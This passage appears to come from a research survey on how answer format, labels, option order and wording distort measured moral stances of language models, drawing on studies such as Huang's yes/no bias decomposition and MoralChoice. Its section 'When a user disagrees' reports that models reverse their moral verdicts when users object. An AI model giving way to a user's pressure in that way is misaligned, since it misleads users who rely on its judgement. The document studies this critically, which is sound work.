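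The cases probably matter more. In 9 of the 14 kidney pairs, the patients differed in only one respect, so even a weak preference for youth or sobriety was enough to decide between them. *Mind the Gap* deliberately set several values against each other in its dilemmas, and its abstract questions asked which value should generally take priority. "It depends" is a more clearly sensible answer to whether privacy should usually outrank care than to a choice between two 32-year-old patients, one of whom drinks more.

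Smaller differences in procedure could also have added to the gap. Dickerson and colleagues kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, so a model that had just made several firm choices might have kept making them. When they removed this history, three models chose the coin slightly more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, always chose it for two pairs of patients who differed only in drinking. The coin was also listed between the two patients, while *Mind the Gap* listed its neutral answers last.

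Temperature had little effect until it was high enough to damage the replies. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin, but they also often produced gibberish, so these choices are poor evidence of moral doubt.

Neither neutrality rate can be treated as a fixed trait of a model. To separate the remaining explanations, a researcher would have to give the same models the same cases and change only the neutral answer. The kidney study did this with five wordings, but *Mind the Gap* did not do it at all. Most of the models in the kidney study are also old now. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

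### Adding a better option

A model may answer "depends" because the action it would choose is not on the list. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding two courses of action to 307 two-option dilemmas. About half of the dilemmas were human conflicts adapted from film plots, and in the rest an AI system had to choose.

One new option, a compromise, had to keep an important aim from each side and include a concrete rule for trading them off. In the neighbour's case, the user might keep the promise but warn him that it ends if he falls again. The other, a reframed option, had to change the conflict, for instance by bringing in another person or a new principle. The user might instead help the neighbour get a fall alarm, so that his safety depends less on what his daughter knows.

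Each option commits the user to doing something, so neither is a hedge. In a forced choice between the original two, however, a model that would otherwise choose the compromise would have to pick a side. If the choice were expanded to include "depends", the model might pick that, and the researcher would record it as undecided.

Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma. The compromise was the most popular of the four options among the people and for most of the models. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 1,745 participants in which 71% chose an intermediate option in a war dilemma at least once.

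The models' results depended heavily on who wrote the new options. People wrote them for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

| Who chose | Share choosing a new option written by people | Share choosing a new option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Average of all 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

A model choosing at random would pick one of the two new options half the time. The average model picked them less often than that when people had written them, but four times out of five when GPT-5 had. The increase was about as large for models from other companies as for GPT-5, so a preference for one's own writing can't explain it. The models may favor a style that many of them share.

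GPT-5 may also have written better options. In a separate comparison, raters preferred its compromises to those from other sources 58% of the time, and preferred the human-written ones 29% of the time. But the people who judged the dilemmas chose GPT-5's options and the human-written ones about equally often. The two sets of options also belonged to different dilemmas, so this experiment cannot show how much of the jump came from the writing.

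The instructions also affected how often models chose the new options. Choi and colleagues had told the models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and the last criterion practically describes a compromise. With a more neutral prompt, all 12 models they retested chose the new options less often. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 66.1% to 53.4%, and GPT-5 from 66.1% to 61.6%.

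Choi and colleagues report that models agreed with people more when people preferred a new option than when they preferred an original one. Much of this difference comes from the models' general tendency to choose new options. In the film-based dilemmas, models chose a new option 69% of the time when most people did, but also 50% of the time when most people preferred an original one. The models' choices followed human judgment to some extent, but the 69% figure alone overstates how closely.

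Adding options also changed which values the models seemed to hold. Another language model labelled the values behind each option. In the film-based dilemmas, "wisdom" rose by 5.8 percentage points among the values people chose and by 5.2 to 8.6 points for seven models. "Freedom" fell by 4.4 to 7.5 points for the models and by less than one point for people. With only the original two options, these models would have seemed to care more about freedom. The rise in "wisdom" may reflect the labelling more than the values themselves, because almost any careful compromise could count as wise.

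### Uncertainty or a trained rule?

A model may give a neutral answer because it is uncertain about the case or because of a trained habit, such as avoiding sides on sensitive topics. Neutral answers that come from uncertainty should appear mostly in close cases and disappear when new facts settle them. Those that come from habit would depend more on the topic, the user or the form of the request.

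Some evidence suggests that neutral answers reflect habit. In Timoneda's scripted conversations, whether Claude took a position on abortion depended on the user's politics, although the moral question was the same. The form of the request also matters. When asked for free-text verdicts, the models Huang tested took a side 97.5% of the time, whereas in another experiment 21% of replies to requests for free-text advice contained no verdict.

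There is also some evidence that models respond to the content of a case. In Choi and colleagues' dilemmas about people's safety and security, both people and models rarely chose the new options and usually committed to one of the original sides. If the models had a general habit of seeking the middle, they would have chosen the new options more often in these dilemmas too.

The kidney study shows that training can make models indecisive, but often in the wrong cases. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin. None of the models had shown indecision before training, and all of them often did afterwards. But more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to show indecision in more than 75% of the cases where the person had not.

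That failure is partly excusable, because each person judged a different set of patients and two people can easily disagree about which pair is too close to call. A simple statistical model fitted to the same decisions predicted only about 64% of them. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can learn how often to hedge without learning when to, so a realistic overall rate of neutral answers doesn't prove that those answers reflect uncertainty.

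Developers also write rules about taking sides. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how its models should behave. In its summary of the document, OpenAI states that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Where a topic has several perspectives, models should describe the significant ones fairly (*Model Spec*, 2025). The latest update, from August 2026, covers teenagers, false premises and candour about a model's abilities. OpenAI lists no change on contested moral questions, though it mentions a few small edits without describing them.

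Most of the rules in the Model Spec are defaults that users and developers can override. A model may therefore be following the rules both when it describes both sides of a question and when it then picks one because the user insists on a lettered answer.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a similar position on contested questions. By default, Claude should offer balanced information and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks directly for its view, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one, but it should generally avoid being deliberately vague, for example by listing arguments only to dodge the question. Anthropic may also give Claude extra guidelines on particular subjects, so the constitution may not contain every rule behind an answer.

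These rules make a hedge harder to interpret, because a model that is allowed to withhold its view may hedge without being undecided. The rules also don't fully determine a model's behaviour. *Mind the Gap* cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who gave models explicit conflicts between values and found that even models trained on the same specification resolved them differently.

A neutral answer can also reflect both uncertainty and training, because a developer may train a model to avoid taking a side specifically when a question is close. A researcher could test for this by asking each question many times as a forced choice and then again with a neutral option added. If the model gives neutral answers mainly on questions where its forced answers were split, those neutral answers carry information about its uncertainty. If it gives them just as often on questions where its forced answers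 all agreed, it has either a lean that doesn't show in its neutral answers or a habit, such as favouring a particular word, that looks like a lean.

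## Option order, labels and the words yes and no

A model that favours the word "no" can look as if it holds a moral view. Suppose a user has promised a man not to tell his daughter about a fall. The user asks, "Should I tell his daughter about the fall?" and the model answers "no", which looks like support for keeping the promise. But if the user asks "Should I keep the promise?" in a new conversation and the model again answers "no", it has advised against both courses. A researcher who asked only one of the questions would record a stance that the other answer contradicts.

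In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder found this pattern in most of the models they tested. In the first of four studies, they gave 22 problems to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine were conflicts between self-interest and the common good. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A habit of answering "no" could explain this result on its own, because "no" means inaction whenever the question is whether to act.

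A second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas. The models still favoured inaction, but most also favoured "no" whichever option it stood for, so a change of wording could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 participants, which used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

Cheung told 404 Media that the yes-no bias was surprising because people don't show it. People do have a related tendency, but it is towards agreement. Respondents in Schuman and Presser's survey experiments were too ready to agree with opposite statements.

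To look for the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without this training and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) quotes Maier as saying that the company induced the biases by training the model to behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. The comparison fits this explanation, but it covers only one family of models.

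### "Case 1" or "(A)"

Labels with no meaning of their own can still affect an answer. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked the public whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and told the model to name the better one. Takemoto then estimated how much each characteristic, such as age or sex, changed a person's chance of being spared.

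Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated part of this experiment in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, with 50,000 scenarios and a small chat version of Llama 2. About 80% of the replies named a case, and 53% of these replies named Case 1. The results were almost identical to Takemoto's. The model seemed to favour larger groups over smaller ones, men over women, the old over the young, and people who crossed on a red light over people who obeyed it.

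When Oh and Demberg replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model's preferences often reversed. They also tried swapping only the labels, so that the first outcome became "Case 2", and swapping the outcomes while leaving the labels in place. A model with a real preference will choose the same outcome after either swap. A model that always picks "Case 1" will choose a different outcome after either swap, while one that always picks the first option will do so only when the outcomes move.

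Takemoto's method also did not spread the characteristics evenly across the two labels. If, for example, Case 1 spared the young in 60% of the scenarios and the old in 40%, a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to favour the young by 20 percentage points, although it ignored age. When Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios with an even spread, some models no longer had significant preferences about several characteristics and seemed to choose at random.

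They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models cannot be upheld. That is reasonable for the preferences they re-tested. But they also gave the models scenarios in which the moral considerations did not conflict, and the models stayed accurate on these when the prompt changed. Labels may therefore matter most when a model has little else to decide by. The kidney study is consistent with this, since the order of the patients changed the models' choices in some pairs but not in most.

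### Separating a word from its place

A yes/no question is harder to interpret than a choice between two cases, because reversing it changes several things at once. If the question is about keeping the promise instead of telling the daughter, support for telling her changes from "yes" to "no". If the prompt ends with "Answer only with yes or no", that support also moves from the first listed answer to the second. If the model's apparent moral view then reverses, the cause could be the word (an answer-word effect) or its place in the list (a position effect).

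Huang designed an experiment to separate them. It used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them copied word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues and one that Huang adapted. Between June and August 2026, Huang sent about 1.35 million requests to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Most ran with more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 23 configurations. Some models refused to answer two veterinary dilemmas, so the main results use the other 18.

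In each dilemma, one course breaks a moral rule or causes harm for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Telling the neighbour's daughter would be the first kind of course, because it breaks a promise for the sake of his safety. Applied to his case, the four versions of the question look like this:

| Question | Order of the listed answers | Answer that supports telling her |
|---|---|---|
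| Do you approve of telling her? | yes or no | "yes", which comes first |
| Do you approve of telling her? | no or yes | "yes", which comes second |
| Do you oppose telling her? | yes or no | "no", which comes second |
| Do you oppose telling her? | no or yes | "no", which comes first |

If the model really favours telling her, it will support telling her more often in all four versions. If it favours the word "yes", it will do so more often in the "approve" questions and less often in the "oppose" questions. If it favours the first answer, it will do so more often only when the answer that supports telling her comes first.

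Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports telling her when "yes" means telling her, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Huang combines them in two ways:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first number, z, estimates the stance. It runs from −1 (always against telling her) to +1 (always in favour), and a pull towards "yes" or "no" cancels out because it raises one of p₊ and p₋ and lowers the other. The second number, b, measures that pull, and the stance cancels out of it. If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.3, then z is 0.2 and b is 0.6, so the model leans slightly towards telling her and strongly towards "yes". A researcher who had asked only whether the model approved would have reported 90% support.

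Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias in the experiment. When "yes" came first in the list, b was −0.91, where a negative value means a bias towards "no". A model with no leaning and a bias of this size would answer "no" more than 95% of the time, both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed.

To divide this bias between the word and its place, Huang repeated the pair of questions with "no" listed first. The pull towards the word "no" still works in the same direction, but a pull towards the last answer now favours "yes". The two effects are therefore:

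word effect = ½ (b with "yes" first + b with "no" first)

position effect = ½ (b with "yes" first − b with "no" first)

For Sonnet 4.5, the word effect was −0.70 and the position effect was −0.21, which add up to a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first. When "no" came first, the position effect worked against the word effect, which implies a bias of −0.49. Swapping the two words in the instruction removed almost half of the bias without changing the moral question.

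The exact size of these effects is uncertain because a set of answers counted only if all four versions gave a readable "yes" or "no", and only 43% of the planned sets for Sonnet 4.5 did. The true bias could be larger or smaller if the unreadable replies would have leaned differently, though a word effect of −0.70 is unlikely to disappear.

Other models showed a different mix of word and position effects. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning favoured the word "no" (−0.40) and the last position (−0.33) about equally. In these yes/no questions, both Gemini models favoured the first answer, while every Claude model with a sizeable position effect favoured the last. With other labels, the same model could favour the opposite end of the list. Researchers therefore cannot correct an old yes/no result by subtracting a standard amount.

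### Agreement without the word "yes"

The word effect could come from a preference for the word "yes" or from a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. To separate these causes, Huang replaced the words with letters, using instructions such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Half of the prompts reversed the letters' meanings, and Huang again varied the order and switched between "approve" and "oppose". Verdict attachment is any preference for the affirming answer that remains after balancing the letters, their order and the wording.

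The table compares three models without reasoning. All four measures run from −1 to +1.

| Model | Yes/no bias with "yes" first | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict attachment with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models had a strong bias when they answered in words and almost no attachment when they answered in letters. GPT-5.6-Luna showed the reverse pattern. It would nearly pass a test that balanced the yes/no question and the order of the answers, since the uncertainty range for its score of −0.08 includes zero. With letters, it gave the affirming answer to about 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions. These two shares would add up to 100% for a consistent model, but Luna's added up to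 142%, and the extra 42 points are its verdict attachment of +0.42.

The effect also appeared with labels other than A and B. Huang repeated the test with four other pairs, including numerals and plus and minus signs, and at three levels of reasoning. Luna favoured the affirming answer in all 15 combinations of labels and reasoning level, by between 0.16 and 0.42. Claude Sonnet 5 had an attachment of +0.26 without reasoning, and GPT-5.4-mini had one of +0.22.

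Huang concludes that a balanced yes/no test hides this attachment. If the pulls simply add together, Luna must also have been pulled towards the word "no" by about the same amount, and the two cancelled out. But the attachment may appear only when a prompt assigns "yes" and "no" to other labels. In that case, the balanced test's result would be correct for yes/no questions but would not apply to letters. Either way, researchers cannot assume that the bias stays the same when they replace words with letters.

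Luna's attachment with A and B depends partly on how the researcher reverses the question. In a further experiment, Huang rewrote each question completely, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". The attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an uncertainty range that included zero. A pull towards "no" of −0.29 also appeared in the yes/no answers, where there had been almost none.

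One reason for the word effects may be that "approve" and "oppose" are not perfect opposites, but this probably does not explain the large ones. A person with mixed feelings about telling the daughter might neither approve nor oppose, and would answer "no" to both questions without any bias towards the word. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, but their word effects were −0.70 and −0.03. If mixed feelings were the cause, these effects should have been more alike.

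The 1.35 million requests are weaker evidence than they seem because no comparison covers more than 18 dilemmas. More requests make the estimate for each dilemma more precise, but a different set of dilemmas could give different averages. All 23 configurations had at least one effect whose 95% range excluded zero, but with hundreds of effects measured, some would do so by chance. After correcting for this within each configuration and ignoring very small effects, Huang still found bias in 20 of the 23.

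### Why close cases are the most exposed

The average bias also depends on which dilemmas a researcher picks, because the bias has little effect when a model is sure of its answer. To study this, Huang needed a measure of stance that didn't use yes/no questions, so the models rated how acceptable each of the two courses was, from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. Huang varied the wording and direction of the scale, rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted the average for one course from the average for the other to get θ. If a model rates telling the daughter at 0.7 and keeping the promise at 0.6, θ is 0.1.

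Ratings can have their own biases, so θ is not a perfect standard. But the estimates varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across forms of the rating question, while the pulls in the yes/no questions reached 0.9.

Huang then fitted a formula that links the rating to the yes/no answer:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. m is how far the form of the question pushes the model, measured on the same scale as θ. s is how gradually the answers change as θ changes. When s is small, a small change in θ can move the model from nearly always choosing one side to nearly always choosing the other.

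Suppose m is 0.4 and s is 0.3. The table compares a dilemma on which the model is almost undecided with one on which it is nearly certain.

| | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| p₊ | σ(0.5/0.3) = 0.84 | σ(1.3/0.3) = 0.99 |
| p₋ | σ(−0.3/0.3) = 0.27 | σ(0.5/0.3) = 0.84 |
| Difference between them (b) | 0.57 | 0.15 |

The push is equally strong in both columns. In the close case, it changes the model's usual answer from supporting the course to rejecting it. In the clear case, the model supports the course under both forms, and the push only makes its answers slightly less uniform. With an s of 0.1, the difference in the clear case would be less than 0.01, so the bias would be almost undetectable.

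A low average bias can therefore mean that the form of the question has little effect on a model, or that the researcher asked about cases on which the model already had firm views. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning is a plausible example of the first, because it was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and its estimated m for the word effect was only −0.03. It may still have some bias, since the uncertainty range runs from −0.12 to 0.09. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three dilemmas. Its average bias was also close to zero, but according to the formula, its firm views partly hid a pull towards "no" and a pull towards the first answer.

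Huang tested the formula on ten further dilemmas with Haiku 4.5. Five of them were written for the experiment, which addressed the concern that the models may have seen the original, published dilemmas in training. Before looking at any yes/no answers, Huang predicted an average word effect of −0.44 and an average position effect of −0.37. The measured effects were −0.49 and −0.32.

Those averages were close, but the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. Reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have predicted the position effect more accurately. The experiment supports using the formula to describe roughly where bias appears, but not to correct the answer to a particular question.

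### What reasoning repaired

Reasoning before answering might remove such errors, because a model that works through a dilemma can base its answer on more than a word or a position. The largest yes/no biases shrank when models reasoned at length. Sonnet 4.5's moved towards zero by 0.70, Haiku 4.5's by 0.31 and Claude Opus 5's by 0.28. At its maximum setting, Opus 5 showed only small effects of every kind.

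But reasoning did not reduce every effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6's position effect shrank from −0.13 to −0.02 at the maximum setting, while its word effect did not clearly change. This comparison is slightly uncertain because Huang collected the maximum-setting answers about two weeks after the others, and the service may have changed in between. GPT-5.4-mini's yes/no bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting, then fell to +0.11 at the high one.

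GPT-5.6-Luna's verdict attachment with A and B fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then to 0.22 across the three settings. The usual test would not have detected this improvement, because the model's yes/no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09.

A setting's name is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of requests, and Sonnet 5 produced none on 99.1%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven tokens. A study that compared these settings to a no-reasoning baseline would find little difference and could wrongly conclude that reasoning doesn't help.

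### Decisions without a set answer

Researchers can avoid any bias from answer words, letters and positions by asking for a decision in free text, as Huang did. Two judge models from different families both classified 97.5% of the 23,035 replies as committing to a course of action, and they never disagreed about which side a committed reply took. Huang concludes that the bias comes from making a model express its decision through a fixed code, not from asking for a decision.

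The free-text verdicts also agreed well with the ratings. Huang correlated the two across the dilemmas within each configuration, and the median correlation was 0.87. The stance from balanced yes/no questions, z, matched the free-text verdicts equally well. This is good evidence that the three methods measure something in common, because a preference for "no" or for the last answer cannot affect a reply written without a list of answers. Yes/no questions can therefore still be useful if a researcher asks them in every version and combines the results.

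The correlation of 0.87 shows mainly that the methods agree on which dilemmas make breaking the rule easier for a model to justify. It does not show that they agree on the level of support, because it could be just as high if every free-text verdict were somewhat more favourable to breaking the rule than the ratings implied. The exact point at which a model changes sides is therefore less certain.

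Gemini 3 Flash rated several sacrificial options as acceptable that the other models generally rejected. On a dilemma labelled "Rwanda", its θ was +0.99, while the average for the other leading models was −0.67. It gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, so it was not just favouring one end of the scale. It also chose the sacrificial option when it answered in free text. A habit of answering in a certain way is not a good explanation for a stance that persists across a reversed scale and free-text answers.

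### When a user disagrees

The answer format can also affect how easily a model appears to give in to a user, a tendency called sycophancy. Huang and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They gave eleven models 240 short accounts of everyday actions, and each model judged every action wrong or acceptable. A user message then objected, and the model answered again. The control conversation was identical but without the objection. The effect of an objection is the difference between the two versions in how often the model reversed its verdict.

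In the two main kinds of objection, the user either stated the opposite opinion, for example "I'm certain this was wrong," or disputed the answer without offering an opinion, for example "I don't think your answer is right." The model gave its second answer in one of three formats: a free reply that ended with a fixed line stating the verdict, a yes/no answer, or a choice between two lettered verdicts.

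Huang and Zhang ranked ten of the models by how much each objection raised their rate of reversal. They left out GPT-6 Astra because they added it to the study late, and it hardly ever reversed its answers. The rankings from different formats agreed well for opposing opinions, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.93 depending on the pair of formats, but much less for disputes, at 0.30 to 0.63. In free replies, for example, the dispute "I don't think your answer is right" raised Haiku 4.5's rate of reversal by 21.7 percentage points, the most of any ranked model, but in the yes/no format it raised the rate by only 4.2 points.

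Some of this disagreement may be noise. Disputes already had smaller effects than opinions, and the yes/no and lettered formats reduced those effects further. When models differ by only a few points, small errors can change their order. But the drop for Haiku 4.5 is too large to dismiss as noise. A developer who relied on its yes/no answers would think it far steadier than its free replies suggest.

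The objections also changed the yes/no bias. Huang and Zhang asked both whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, and measured how far the two "yes" rates together exceeded 100%, which is the same quantity as b. Without an objection, it was at most 6.6 points in either direction. With an objection, it moved clearly towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and objection, and clearly towards "yes" in 9. The largest shift was 26.4 points, for Sonnet 4.6 when the user was certain of the opposite view.

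A researcher could easily misread such a shift. Suppose that a model judges an action acceptable and the user objects. If the model then answers "no", it looks like it is giving in when the question is "Was it acceptable?" but keeping its original judgment when the question is "Was it wrong?" Averaging the results across the two wordings removes most of the problem, unless the model already answers one of them the same way every time.

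The shift towards "no" also makes the two kinds of objection look more alike than they are. In free replies, the models' ranking for giving way to opinions had almost no correlation, on average, with their ranking for giving way to disputes (−0.01). In the yes/no format, the correlation rose to 0.65. It was 0.34 when Huang and Zhang used only the question in which a reversal required a "yes", so that a pull towards "no" could not produce one.

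As with the moral dilemmas, opposing opinions had the most effect on close cases. In free replies, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on cases where the model's own earlier answers had been divided than on cases where all 21 had agreed. The opinion made Sonnet 5 reverse its verdict 25.5 points more often on average, but 91.7 points more often on the ten cases it was least certain about. Because there were so many settled cases, they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions influenced most.

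## The wording of the question

Rewording a moral question can change its meaning, whereas swapping two answer labels does not. Suppose a user asks whether to tell the neighbour's daughter about his fall, and the model answers "no". In a new conversation, the user asks whether it would be wrong to tell her, and the model again answers "no". The two answers are compatible, because telling her could be acceptable without being the best thing to do. To find out whether a model's stance stays the same when a question is reworded, a researcher therefore has to decide whether the two versions have the same meaning, as well as measure how much the answers change.

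### Separating indecision from inconsistency

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, developed a way to measure the change. They built MoralChoice, a survey of scenarios with two possible actions each, and gave it to 28 models. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, neither action is clearly better, such as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life.

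"Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs" used three question templates for each scenario. The first asked which action the model would take and offered the letters A and B as answers. The second asked the same question but told the model to copy out its chosen action. The third asked, "Do you prefer [action 1] over [action 2]?" and required a yes or no. Each template presented the actions in both orders, making six forms of each question.

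Scherrer and colleagues' basic measure is the action likelihood, the probability that a model's reply expresses a preference for a given action. It adds up the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning, so "A" and "(A)" count together. They estimated it by sampling five or ten replies to each of the six forms of the question at temperature 1. The marginal action likelihood is the average over the six forms.

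They measure uncertainty with entropy. If a model chooses one of two actions with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 if the model always chooses the same action and 1 if it chooses each action half the time. The average entropy of the six forms shows how undecided the model is under a typical wording. Another score, question-form consistency, compares the forms with one another. It is 1 minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far each form's probabilities lie from the overall average. These quantities are related:

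entropy of the average = average entropy + (1 − consistency)

A model can therefore look undecided overall because its answers vary when the same wording is repeated or because they change from one wording to the next. The table shows how three invented models answer six forms of the question about the neighbour's fall.

| Model | Chance of "tell her" in three forms | Chance in the other three | Overall average | Average entropy | Consistency |
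|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Certain but contradictory | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Somewhere between | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The contradictory model gives firm advice every time, but the advice depends entirely on how the user asks. A researcher who reported only the overall average would miss this and call all three models undecided.

Low consistency can have different causes, which the score alone does not distinguish. A model would score zero on the lettered questions if it always answered "A", and zero on the preference questions if it always answered "yes". Averaging can also hide refusals. If a model gave no valid answer to a question form, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a likelihood of 50%, the same as for an evenly split model.

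Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Six small models were uncertain even in the clear cases. The three from OpenAI strongly favored one action under each wording, but that action changed with the wording. The three from Google and BigScience were uncertain under each wording, and their answers changed little between wordings.

Seven models had a clear preference in most of the ambiguous cases. The entropy of their average answers was about 0.7, equivalent to choosing one action roughly 80% of the time. That figure alone does not establish a stable preference, since a model that chose one action in five forms of the question and the other in the sixth would have an entropy of 0.65. Scherrer and colleagues compared the preferences of only those models that were both certain and consistent. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's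 PaLM 2 agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement, but they did not test this.

The method assumes that all six forms mean the same thing, which is doubtful. Someone might prefer that a dying mother's suffering end and still refuse to help her die, so "Which would you do?" and "Do you prefer?" can have different answers. Most models were more uncertain on the preference template, and the difference in meaning could be part of the reason.

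All 28 models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the scenarios. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), for example, uses them to test whether verdicts stay the same when the order of presentation is reversed. It treats the result only as a measure of consistency, because a model can be consistently wrong.

### Reversed scales and paraphrases

Reversing a rating scale is one of the few rewordings that certainly keep a question's meaning. If 7 means "strongly agree" on one scale and "strongly disagree" on the other, a model that answers 6 on one should answer 2 on the other.

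*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 15 models, using the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire designed for people. Five of its nine statements concern impartial beneficence, the idea that we should help strangers as much as those close to us, even at great personal sacrifice. The other four concern instrumental harm, which means hurting some people to help a greater number. The researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, which varied the order of the answers and whether a high number meant agreement. In a preliminary test, GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly between versions, although all six had the same meaning.

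They averaged the versions to cancel such effects. But a model that always answered "7" would then score 4, the neutral midpoint, so they also discarded results with high variance. This left 25 of 30 measurements, which they call consistent.

That count is weaker evidence than it seems. Marraffini and colleagues chose the cut-off by looking at a histogram, and their variance combines differences between instructions with differences between statements. A model that answered each statement the same way under every instruction could still fail the test if its answers varied between statements, while a model that always answered "4" would pass. Separating the two kinds of variation, as MoralChoice does, would have avoided this problem.

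Ten of the 11 remaining scores for instrumental harm were below the human average of 3.31, which suggests that the low scores did not come only from a tendency to choose one end of the scale. The results for impartial beneficence were more mixed. Many smaller models endorsed it much more than people did, but GPT-4 scored 3.64, close to the human average of 3.65, and Claude 3 Opus scored 3.13.

Researchers have to check ordinary paraphrases more carefully. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or an object. The researchers kept 262 versions that passed checks on meaning and wording, then inspected 50 themselves and found no change of meaning. The four models they tested put the living being first about as often as they had with the original wording. However, an average can stay the same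 even when individual answers flip in opposite directions.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a precise rate, but *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that surface edits flipped only 7.5% of verdicts on Reddit dilemmas, while changing the narrator flipped 24.3%.

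These models look much steadier than the two that Röttger and colleagues tested on the Political Compass, but the comparison exaggerates any improvement. Röttger's models were tested with ten wordings and Madur's with two, so Röttger's had more chances to give inconsistent answers.

In *Framing Matters* (2026), retelling a case in value-laden language raised the flip rate 21 percentage points above the rate for plain paraphrases. More vivid narration had no additional effect.

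### The trolley problem in several wordings

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path.

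Their prompt named the dilemma without describing it: "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It then required a yes or no and the number of people who would die. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave this prompt and several variations to four OpenAI models, 100 times each. The table shows the share of answers in favour of pulling the lever.

| Model | Original prompt | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Dilemma described in full | "Is it morally permissible?" |
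|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o's 14% reflects safety refusals triggered by a request for advice, not a moral objection to pulling the lever. GPT-4o did avoid a clear answer in 69% of its replies to the original prompt. But the fully described version also asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered "yes" every time, so a request for advice alone does not explain the refusals.

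The request may have this effect only when the prompt leaves out the details. Some of GPT-4o's replies asked which scenario the user meant. The demand for a number of deaths may also have mattered, since the described and permissibility prompts, as printed, do not include it.

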